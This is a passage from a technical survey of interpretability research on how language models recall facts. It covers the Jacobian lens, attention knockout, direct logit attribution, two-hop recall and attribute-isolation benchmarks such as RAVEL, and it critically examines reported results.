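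They then tried sixteen functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps per function. The right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the change. At normal strength, success ranged from 42 of 48 trials for swaps between countries to none of 48 for swaps between numbers.

Success depended on how strongly the vector already pointed along the original word's J-lens vector, and for numbers it hardly pointed that way. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the tokens for "three" or "seven".

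Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have affected at most one of the answers. This is probably right, but it doesn't strictly follow, because a J-lens vector is an average over many contexts and could overlap with several separate copies at once. The swap might also replace a general Frenchness with a general Chineseness, to which the model adds "capital" or "language" in parallel, as in Nanda's suggestion about two-hop facts. On any of these accounts, the direction identifies the country as a whole and doesn't isolate its capital from its language.

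### Whether one-step recall needs these directions

Gurnee and colleagues classify one-step factual recall as an automatic process that doesn't depend on the word-like part of the stream. If they are right, the Jacobian lens is of limited use for finding where a model stores the fact that Paris is in France.

Their broadest evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a model's activity to see what stops working. At each position, across a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the stream's component along each, except where the vector's word was among the unaltered model's ten most likely outputs. When they ablated the most layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop facts fell to nearly zero. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and SQuAD, a reading test, stayed at or near normal. On TriviaQA, it did much worse than an unaltered Haiku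 4.5, which is a smaller model.

SQuAD doesn't test stored facts, because the model only has to find the answer in the passage. MMLU does require knowledge, but it supplies the options, and recognising the right answer may be much easier than producing it. TriviaQA is the closest of the three to recalling a fact and stating it, and it is the only one where scores drop. However, trivia questions often describe a thing without naming it, so for some of them the model must first identify the thing, and the answers can be several tokens long. Either of these might explain the drop even if plain recall is unaffected.

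Because the ablation exempts likely outputs, it leaves the direction for "France" in place when the model is about to output "France". It therefore can't show whether recall would work without the direction for the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked Sonnet 4.5 which country each sentence described. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" between 38% and 54% of the model's depth made essentially no difference to its answers, but removing it between 75% and 92% made the model less likely to answer "France". When they instead asked for a country that the sentence was *not* describing, removing the earlier vector made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. So the model can name a country without the earlier word-like representation, while the later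 one seems to be part of preparing that output.

The swap results are compatible with the removal results, although they seem to conflict. "The capital of France is" is a one-step question, and swapping the J-lens vector for "France" changes the model's answer. Removing the word-like part leaves more than 90% of the country's representation in place, which may be enough to find the capital. Swapping adds a strong signal for a different country, and the answer changes to match. Removal tests whether recall needs these directions, while swapping tests whether they can redirect it, much as destroying and restoring a site can give different results.

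Zahedi and colleagues found the same responsiveness in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers. Their prompts gave five examples of countries and capitals and then named a sixth country. At that country's token, in a single layer, they removed the country's direction and added twice as much of another country's direction.

| Change at the subject's token in Gemma-3-4B-it | New capital | New company for a product |
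|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions, at their best layer (20 or 21) | 73% | 45% |
| Logit lens directions, same layer | 2% | 16% |
| Random direction, same size | 0% | 1% |
| The whole vector from a prompt about the new subject | 99% | 95% |

The J-lens swap moved the vector by only 1 to 5% of its length, and when it failed, the model kept its original answer. Because the change was at one token and one layer, it locates the effect more precisely than the swaps on Claude did. It is also strong evidence that these directions affect one-step recall. It is still unclear whether recall depends on them, since the rest of the vector might have produced the right answer alone.

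Zahedi and colleagues also found that the two lenses give different directions for the same word, especially in earlier layers. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Pushing the last token towards "Tokyo" made the model output the word from layer 7 onwards with the logit lens direction, but only from layer 28 with the J-lens direction. Roughly, the logit lens direction makes the model output a word, while the J-lens direction makes the word available for later layers to use. "The direction for France" is therefore ambiguous unless one names the lens.

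### What the lens misses

#### Names of several tokens

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many city names take more than one token. "San" could be the start of San Francisco, San Diego or San Antonio. Averaging over a name's tokens didn't help, and the lens got steadily worse as the hidden concept grew longer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) works around this on open models by taking the best rank among the first tokens of each main word in a name, excluding tokens that two candidates share.

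Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, and averaged the stream at the last position. If μ(w) is that average for word w, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, the word's direction is

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ(w) − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these vectors changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the first tokens of the two names did not do. The template lens did about equally well on names of one to four tokens. But it learns from passages where the model is about to say the word, so it shares the tuned lens's habit of showing the answer too early.

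#### Early layers

On Sonnet 4.5, the readings make sense from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and those in the last few layers show the model's prediction for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues set these limits using statistics such as how sharply the scores peak and how many neighbouring positions in a row have the same top word. They acknowledge that these statistics all come from the lens, so the early noise might mean that the lens fails in those layers.

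One of their experiments does not use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the resulting vector moved smoothly between the vectors for the two countries as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near one country's vector, then switched abruptly to the other's. Something about the model therefore changes at that depth, but this is not evidence that earlier layers hold no facts.

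If Claude is similar to GPT-2 XL, Llama and Qwen, much of its fact lookup happens before the lens gives usable readings. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL peaked at about 31% of depth. In experiments by Hochman and colleagues, the subject's vector needed to develop for only 14% of the layers in Llama and 22% in Qwen, on average. The layer where the lens becomes usable may differ between models, though. In Gemma, the lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 on.

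#### Words with many meanings

Zahedi and colleagues tried their swaps on antonyms and on translation from English to French, and at most 7% worked. Replacing the whole vector worked in 80 to 88% of cases, so the site held information that the lens didn't show. At layer 4, the lens ranked a word only about 200th at the word's own token, and words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. They attribute this to averaging over contexts, which keeps only what is consistent across a word's uses. Names of countries are used in much the same way everywhere, whereas "flat" has 24 senses. The lens is therefore likely to work better for facts about places than for general vocabulary, and a word's absence from the lens's output is weak evidence that the vector lacks it.

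Researchers have already proposed improvements. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the averaged Jacobian as an expectation over the model's later outputs. They find that its useful signal comes from predictions a short way ahead and from a small number of concepts, and that separating these out makes intermediate concepts easier to read. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes Ayonrinde and Lindsey's "J++-lens", which keeps the formula but estimates the matrix differently.

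### Readable but unused

An accurate reading doesn't show that the model uses the word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and replaced the name of each passage's language with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When they asked the model for the language, a famous author in it, or the currency its country used before the euro, it answered for the new language. When they asked it to continue the Spanish passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in all these tasks.

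*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reaches a similar view of the lens in experiments on Minerva-7B, an open model. The Jacobian lens revealed much more than the logit lens in the later middle layers, but the paper describes it as more useful for reading than for intervening. The paper's causal tests used only 25 prompts, 18 of them of one type. Zahedi and colleagues report that in two-hop questions about capitals, the unstated state or country can be read at both the city's token and the last token, but changing it redirects the answer only when the change is made at the city's token.

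## How a fact travels from the subject to the answer

In the Space Needle prompt, attention has to move information from "le" to "of", where the model produces its answer. This information could be the answer itself or something that other components turn into the answer.

The standard account of how this happens comes largely from Geva and colleagues. For the Space Needle it goes like this:

1. In the early layers, attention gathers the name at "le", the only one of its four tokens that can receive information from all the others.
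2. MLPs at "le" respond to the name and add vectors for things associated with the building, such as Seattle, towers and tourism.
3. Attention carries the relation, mainly from "located" and "city", to "of".
4. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads at "of" read from "le" and write Seattle into the stream at "of".

Because "le" comes before the question, the model has to add many attributes there and choose between them later.

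### Blocking attention between positions

Geva and colleagues tested the order of these steps with attention knockout. A head at "of" gives each position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Knockout sets a chosen position's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. If a head's weights were 0.5 on "le", 0.3 on "city" and 0.2 on "of", blocking "le" would change them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Unlike causal tracing, which changes what a site contains, knockout leaves the vector at "le" intact, so it tests whether the last position needs to read that vector directly at that layer.

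Information might reach the last position at any of several neighbouring layers, so the researchers blocked it across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 facts that it got right. Blocking information from the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking information from the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

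In GPT-2 XL, they also let the last position read only one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived when that token was the subject's last. Otherwise, its probability typically fell by 50 to 100%.

Some of the damage from blocking the subject is unrelated to the fact, because blocking the first token of a prompt hurts these models whatever the token is. Leaving that token unblocked reduced the largest effect of blocking the subject from 60% to 40%, although information about the relation still arrived before information about the subject. In "Paris is in the country of", the subject is the first token, so knockout can't easily separate the two effects. Knockout can also miss information that moved between tokens before the blocked layers.

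The same order appears in later work. In *Relation Before Entity*, the relation began to control the output from the last position earlier than the subject did, by 31 to 44% of the network's depth. The size of this gap depends on the threshold for "control", but the order held in all 16 combinations of model and threshold. However, the two stages can overlap. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout experiment with English and non-English prompts, and for both, the subject and the relation reached the last token within layers 10 to 20.

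### What collects at the subject

To find out what information about the subject was available to the last position, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-ranked words. They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of these words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, after removing common words. The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these words could not be read from the name alone.

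In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at this position reduced the attributes rate by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that MLPs supply most of the associations in that model. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

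The attributes rate measures association, which is looser than knowledge. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high rate also doesn't mean the answer to a particular question is prominent. Answers that attention later extracted had an average rank of about 1,000 at the subject, in a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens.

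### Extraction at the last position

Geva and colleagues next applied the lens to what each attention layer added at the last position. They counted an extraction whenever the top-ranked word was the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLPs.

Blocking the subject reduced the attention layers' extraction rate in GPT-2 XL from 68.2% to 30.2%. Extraction also depends on what the layers have added at the subject. Giving the attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%.

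The heads may do more than copy, since an answer that ranks about 1,000th at the subject ranks first in the attention layer's output. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. The step from the building to its city may therefore happen partly during the transfer.

Other researchers divide the process into more stages. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a four-stage version in which enrichment and extraction happen once for the entity and again for the relation.

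### Direct logit attribution

The standard account is incomplete, because for nearly a third of GPT-2 XL's correct answers, no attention layer ranked the answer first. One possible explanation is that several components each add a little to the right answer's score, so no single one has to rank it first.

Direct logit attribution measures such contributions. Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each token's logit splits into one term per component:

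logit(t) ≈ u(t)·o₁/s + u(t)·o₂/s + … + u(t)·oₙ/s

Here u(t) is the unembedding vector for token t, each o is what one component added to the stream, and s is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so its term splits further into a contribution from each position.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this method on Pythia-2.8b. In the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", one head in layer 23 added 1.257 to the logit of "Italy". Of this, 0.960 came from the subject's tokens and 0.304 from the relation's, while the rest of the prompt contributed a very small negative amount. The same head added 0.938 to the logit of "Rome", which is the city where the Colosseum stands but the wrong answer to a prompt about its country.

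With made-up numbers, the Space Needle prompt could work like this:

| Contribution to the logit | Seattle | tower | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Read from the relation | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The subject's contribution gives "Seattle" and "tower" about the same score, and the relation's contribution gives "London" the highest score. Their sum puts "Seattle" well above the other two. If these were the only three words, the softmax would give "Seattle" 49% from the subject alone, 36% from the relation alone and 82% from the sum.

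### Selecting the answer or adding it up

Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution to the right answer's logit, measured relative to the average token, in 106 prompts covering ten relations. Subject heads, which read mainly from the subject, provided 18%, and relation heads, which read mainly from the relation, provided 24%. Mixed heads, which read from both, provided 27%, and MLPs at the last position provided 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the right answer's logit.

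In this model, the relation heads and MLPs raised the logits of many possible answers by amounts that hardly depended on the subject. They help the model name a country but do little to favor Italy over Spain. An experiment that measures only the logit difference between Italy and Spain would therefore miss most of their contribution.

To check that each kind of contribution matters, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct effect on the logits but left its effect on later layers, so that other components would not compensate. The table gives the resulting increase in loss for two relations.

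| Removed contribution | "is in the country of" | "plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 250% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 710% | 254% |
| Mixed heads | 375% | 346% |
| MLPs | 207% | 483% |

This differs somewhat from the standard account, in which the relation at "of" acts as a query that selects the right attribute from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that paid more attention to the subject when the prompt called for a suitable attribute, and all of them dealt with countries. Many subject heads extracted the same attribute whatever the question was. One raised the score of "basketball" even when the question was which country Michael Jordan was from.

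The two accounts agree on much of the process, including the enrichment of the subject, but differ on how the model avoids answering with the wrong attribute. If the model selects the right attribute, a head that reads cities attends to "le" mainly when the prompt calls for a city. If the model adds separate contributions, that head writes Seattle whichever attribute the prompt calls for, and Seattle becomes the answer because the relation also raises the scores of cities. The evidence from Pythia-2.8b favours addition, but the dataset is small and consists mostly of common categories such as countries and sports.

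Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects. It gives no credit to an MLP that adds Seattle at "le", because that MLP's output reaches the answer only through an attention head. The 30% for MLPs therefore measures their direct contribution at the last position and excludes their role at the subject.

Larger models may mix the information earlier. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured the right sport for each player while attending only to the relation's tokens. When they blocked attention from those tokens to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for every player. Information about the player had evidently travelled to the word "sport" and then to the last position. Blocking the direct path from "le" to "of" would not stop a fact from taking this route.

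#### Two other decompositions

Yu (2023), in a post presenting *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers*, analyzed how a 16-layer model completes "The capital of France is". Yu compared the logit of "Paris" with those of "London", another capital, and "Bordeaux", another French city. Attention in layers 12 to 15 raised Paris above London, using information from the position of "France". MLPs in layers 11 to 13 helped raise Paris above Bordeaux, and most of these contributions depended on earlier attention to "capital". So one part of the model supplied the information that the answer is French, and another supplied the information that it is a capital, as in the additive account.

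Yu also found that, with the attention weights held fixed, the token embedding of "France" contributed more to the first of these effects than the output of any single layer. The heads could apparently get Paris from the word itself, with little enrichment. This may be easier for a country named by one common token than for a building whose name takes four.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found two similar paths with a different method. They trained a substitute for a model's MLPs, made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. When an 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path ran from the player to basketball and the other from "plays" and "sport" to sports in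 general. Suppressing either path greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other path.

This supports the additive account, although the graphs hold attention weights fixed. They show what moved between positions but not why a head attended where it did, so they can't rule out that the relation also leads heads to attend to the subject.

### When the relation comes first

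In "The city that contains the Space Needle is", the word "city" comes before the subject. Attention can therefore carry information about it to the subject's last token, "le", where the model could select Seattle. The last position would then only have to copy the answer. A lens at "le" might rank Seattle well above the building's other attributes, whereas with the usual word order Seattle would be one of many attributes there.

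The evidence for such a shift is mixed. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by word order and found that the subject's information reached the last position in the same range of layers either way. When the relation came before the subject, blocking it did more damage, and the damage was spread over all the layers. But in those prompts the relation usually includes the first token, which these models need for other reasons.

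*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) compared prompts that begin with the subject to prompts such as "Tell me that the capital of France is". At the last position, the relation took effect before the subject in both kinds of prompt, but the gap between relation and subject was much less clear in the second kind.

Questions whose answers depend on a date give better evidence that earlier words can change recall at the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) used knockout to trace information from the date and found two routes. The information reached the subject's tokens in earlier layers and went directly to the last position in later ones. Blocking its flow to the relation's tokens had little effect. A search for a time-dependent fact therefore has to include the text before the subject as well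 as the subject's own tokens.

### Facts that need two steps

The depth at which a fact appears matters more when the model has to use it to find another fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and the Texas features combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

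They then tested this in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model produce words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping unspoken intermediates with the Jacobian lens tests the same idea in newer Claude models.

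This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step for this prompt, though the graph also contained a shortcut that worked alongside that step. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from successes, and report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some swaps needed a larger change, particularly when the replacement for Texas was not a US state.

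#### When the first step comes too late

A transformer applies each layer only once. Suppose a model has to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and the MLPs that store facts about John Lennon's marriage are in layers 8 to 15. If the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 20, those MLPs have already run. It could then fail even though it answers each half correctly as a separate question.

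In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this in six models. They started with 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those that a model could answer with the subject or the first relation missing. They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could decode the intermediate entity (Lennon) at the subject's last token, and the answer (Yoko Ono) at the last position. The failures in the table are questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately.

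| Model (layers) | Intermediate first decoded: successes, failures | Answer first decoded: successes, failures | Failures that back-patching could fix: subject, last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9, 9.1 | 16.2, 17.5 | 41%, 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7, 7.4 | 16.9, 16.9 | 32%, 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9, 11.9 | 13.5, 17.2 | 39%, 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1, 29.2 | 30.7, 35.9 | 57%, 58% |
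| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4, 4.9 | 14.1, 13.6 | 66%, 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0, 6.3 | 13.5, 17.2 | 63%, 62% |

The intermediate comes before the answer in every model, as the two-step account predicts. The evidence that failures come from late intermediates is weaker. Compared with successes, the intermediate in failures appears clearly later in three models, negligibly later in LLaMA 2 7B and slightly earlier in the other two. Patchscopes may also place the intermediate too early, because its second run can look up the performer on its own.

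The last column reports a more direct test, called back-patching. Biran and colleagues saved a vector from a later layer and put it back at the same position in an earlier layer of a second run, so that the layers in between could process it again. For 32 to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

However, a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of layers, and back-patching counted as a success if it worked for any one of them. Some pairs might work by chance, so the figures would be more informative if compared with the success rate of the same number of random changes of similar size. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

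#### Longer chains and other failures

The intermediate answer need not appear at the subject's position. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of two-hop generalisation, used the logit lens on one model and found that the intermediate answer was readable at the first relation's position by layer 5, before the second step began. This is expected if the subject comes before the relation.

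When a question has more steps, facts become decodable in a less regular order across the layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They found the expected order on two-step questions. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, they could decode the final answer at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate at the subject only from layer 5.6. A strict step-by-step process could not produce that order.

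Liu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding words can trigger early retrieval of a likely answer, and that later attention layers then select from what the model has retrieved. An early answer might also be a guess that hardly depends on the subject. To test whether early answers influence the output, they replaced early vectors near the end of the question with vectors from a run in which noise was added to the subject. In GPT-J this did more damage than the same change at the subject, so those early vectors must have carried something about the subject. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3. The four-step inversion was clear in Llama 3 but not in GPT-J, where the answer appeared at layer 9.5, after the first intermediate at layer 5.4. The early answers in Llama 3 may therefore contribute little to its final output.

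Late recall can't explain every two-step failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on questions whose facts were all in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more said who was born in the same year as whom. The model had to give a year without writing out the intermediate person. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The questions required no stored facts, so the failures can't have come from needing knowledge stored in layers the model had already passed.

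## Isolating one attribute of a city

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" inside Claude, its answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed. A harder test is to change one attribute and leave the others alone. For Paris, a researcher would look for the part of the city's vector that encodes its country and change only that part. The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Replacing the whole vector with Tokyo's can't pass this test, because that changes the language as well as the country.

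### Patching part of a vector

An interchange intervention on a subspace copies only the part of a vector that lies in that subspace. It needs two prompts. The model completes the base prompt, such as "Paris is in the country of", while the source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", supplies the new contents. Let h_base and h_source be the vectors at the last tokens of the two names after the same layer, and let the columns of a matrix P be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The patched vector is

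h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Multiplying by PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. Suppose P has a single column, d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the vectors are (1, 2, 3) for Paris and (6, 7, 4) for Tokyo. The difference is (5, 5, 1) and its dot product with d is 7, so the patch adds 7d:

h′ = (1, 2, 3) + (4.2, 5.6, 0) = (5.2, 7.6, 3)

A later component that reads along d now gets 9.2, as it would for Tokyo. A component that reads along a perpendicular direction, such as (0.8, −0.6, 0), still gets −0.4, as it did for Paris. If the model stored the country along d and the language along perpendicular directions, this patch would pass the test.

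To find such a subspace, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023. It works by trial and correction:

1. Start with k random perpendicular unit vectors.
2. Run the base prompt with the patch from the source prompt in place.
3. Measure how far the output is from the answer the patch should produce. Here the loss is −log p("Japan").
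4. Adjust the k vectors to reduce the loss, keep them perpendicular and of unit length, and repeat with other pairs of cities.

DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and, unlike a probe, learns which part of the vector to replace so that the model itself gives a different answer. But this loss only rewards changing the country and has no term for keeping the language the same.

### The RAVEL benchmark

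Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to run this kind of test at scale. It has 3,552 cities and 150 prompt templates for them, and also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Some source prompts ask about an attribute of the other city, and others are Wikipedia sentences that only mention it. They patched the residual stream of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters at the last token of each name (for "Paris", the token "is"), tried all 32 layers and reported the results from the best one.

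They scored each subspace in two ways. The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source's. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) ÷ 2

A patch that does nothing can score 50 on this average. If the model answers every unpatched prompt correctly and the two cities always differ, the patch scores 0 for cause and 100 for isolation. A score near 50 is therefore weak evidence that a method has isolated anything.

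Huang and colleagues compared eight methods, testing each on entities left out of training and, separately, on prompt templates left out of training:

| What the patch replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected main axes of variation (PCA) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace found by a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
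| Selected coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected coordinates, trained for isolation too | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A DAS subspace, trained for isolation too | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods in the last four rows are trained on the answers the patched model should give, and they did best on new entities. The coordinate methods train a mask that assigns each coordinate a number between 0 and 1. During training, each number moves to one end of that range, so the coordinate is either kept or replaced. DAS did better than these masks, which fits the earlier evidence that attributes don't align with single coordinates.

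Multi-task DAS (MDAS), in the last row, adds the missing term to the loss. For a country subspace, it also patches prompts about the language, the continent and so on, and penalises the model whenever their answers change:

loss = cause loss + average isolation loss over the other attributes

MDAS can score well with about 4% of the vector, or roughly 164 of Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, as expected, because replacing the largest possible subspace means replacing the whole vector.

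#### Which attributes come apart

In one example from Huang and colleagues, patching the subspace for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. The model may represent the two attributes in overlapping directions, or it may represent them separately and use the continent to work out the time zone in later layers. The isolation score counts the change as a failure in both cases, even though moving Paris to Asia should change its time zone. The problem is worse for country and continent, because a perfect score requires the model to place Paris in Japan while keeping it in Europe.

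Plain DAS often changed a city's continent and time zone, whichever attribute it was trained on. MDAS greatly reduced this, so much of the overlap came from how DAS chose its subspaces. Even with MDAS, latitude and longitude remained hard to separate, as did country and language. All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs, which makes it less likely that the difficulty comes from one training procedure. Language and continent could be separated.

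Changing Paris's country while keeping its language French is one of the hardest versions of the test, because the model might use one shared representation of "French" for the nationality and the language, or it might look up the language from the country.

#### How separation changes with depth

In the early layers of Llama 2, the country subspaces that MDAS found didn't work on unfamiliar cities. From layer 8 onwards they changed the country fairly reliably, but they also disturbed other attributes. Isolation then rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score was highest.

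This fits the idea that early vectors mostly identify the city and later layers add its attributes. If the layer 4 vector encodes only that the city is Paris, it may contain no country to replace, and there is no reason to expect a subspace that works for the training cities to work for others. By layer 16, the model may have written the language into the stream separately, so changing the country no longer changes the language. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they note that an entity's attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers, which patching one site would miss.

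### Newer models and sparse autoencoders

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B in *MIB*, a broader benchmark of interpretability methods. They used three attributes of cities and patched either the last token of the city's name or the last token of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of patched prompts for which the model gave the expected answer at each method's best layer, with Gemma first and Llama second.

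| What the patch replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DAS subspace | 85, 83 | 67, 64 | 70, 70 |
| Selected coordinates | 71, 80 | 65, 59 | 58, 64 |
| Selected SAE features | 72, 72 | 56, 57 | 59, 57 |
| The whole vector | 62, 62 | 57, 53 | 56, 57 |

Half of the prompts are about the attribute that the patch should change and half are about one it should preserve, so a patch that does nothing again gets at least about half of them right. The 67% score for the country is modest by comparison. The continent scores are harder to judge because two cities often share a continent, and the correct answer is then the same whether or not the patch transfers the continent. Mueller and colleagues read the results as evidence that the attributes can be separated, but the evidence in the table is stronger for continents than for countries.

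SAE features did no better overall than raw coordinates, which is disappointing for a method meant to find separate concepts. The comparison with DAS is somewhat unfair to SAEs, since DAS can learn a new subspace for each attribute, whereas an SAE is limited to features it learned from general text, without training on the task. Still, a dictionary with one clean direction for each country should have beaten the coordinates.

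#### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to make the task as easy as possible. They kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew when given five examples in the prompt. This left 40 cities. They then trained masks over the features of four publicly available SAEs, over plain coordinates and over directions learned by DAS. These are the results after layer 1 when the aim was to change the country and keep the continent:

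| Features | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the OpenAI SAE matches plain coordinates and the other SAEs fall short. The individual results seem less favourable to both the OpenAI SAE and plain coordinates. To change the country, the mask over plain coordinates replaced 89% of them, nearly the whole vector. To change the continent and keep the country, it replaced only 12%. The country then stayed right 97% of the time, but the continent was right only 48% of the time. Replacing everything in the first case and nothing in the second would give roughly these scores if just under half of the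 city pairs shared a continent. The OpenAI SAE scored almost the same as plain coordinates in both cases, so it may have matched a baseline that barely separated country from continent.

The SAEs performed poorly partly because they reconstructed the vector imperfectly. Even without a patch, replacing the vector after layer 1 with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction reduced the model's accuracy on the country prompts to 56%. The second Apollo SAE's reconstruction reduced it to 1%, although its reconstructions worked much better at layer 5. With the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction, accuracy stayed at 95%, so reconstruction errors can't explain why that SAE failed to separate the two attributes.

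The DAS result is impressive but may not extend beyond these cities. Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs of cities at random, so the same 40 cities appeared in both training and testing. Forty vectors in 768 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear method has a lot of freedom to fit each one individually. The country subspace also used about 584 of those dimensions (76%). Since early-layer subspaces in Llama 2 failed on unfamiliar cities, a score of 94% at layer 1 is weak evidence of a general country subspace there.

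#### Better dictionaries

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and included RAVEL among their tests. In that test, a mask selects which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and the SAE decodes the result into a residual stream vector.

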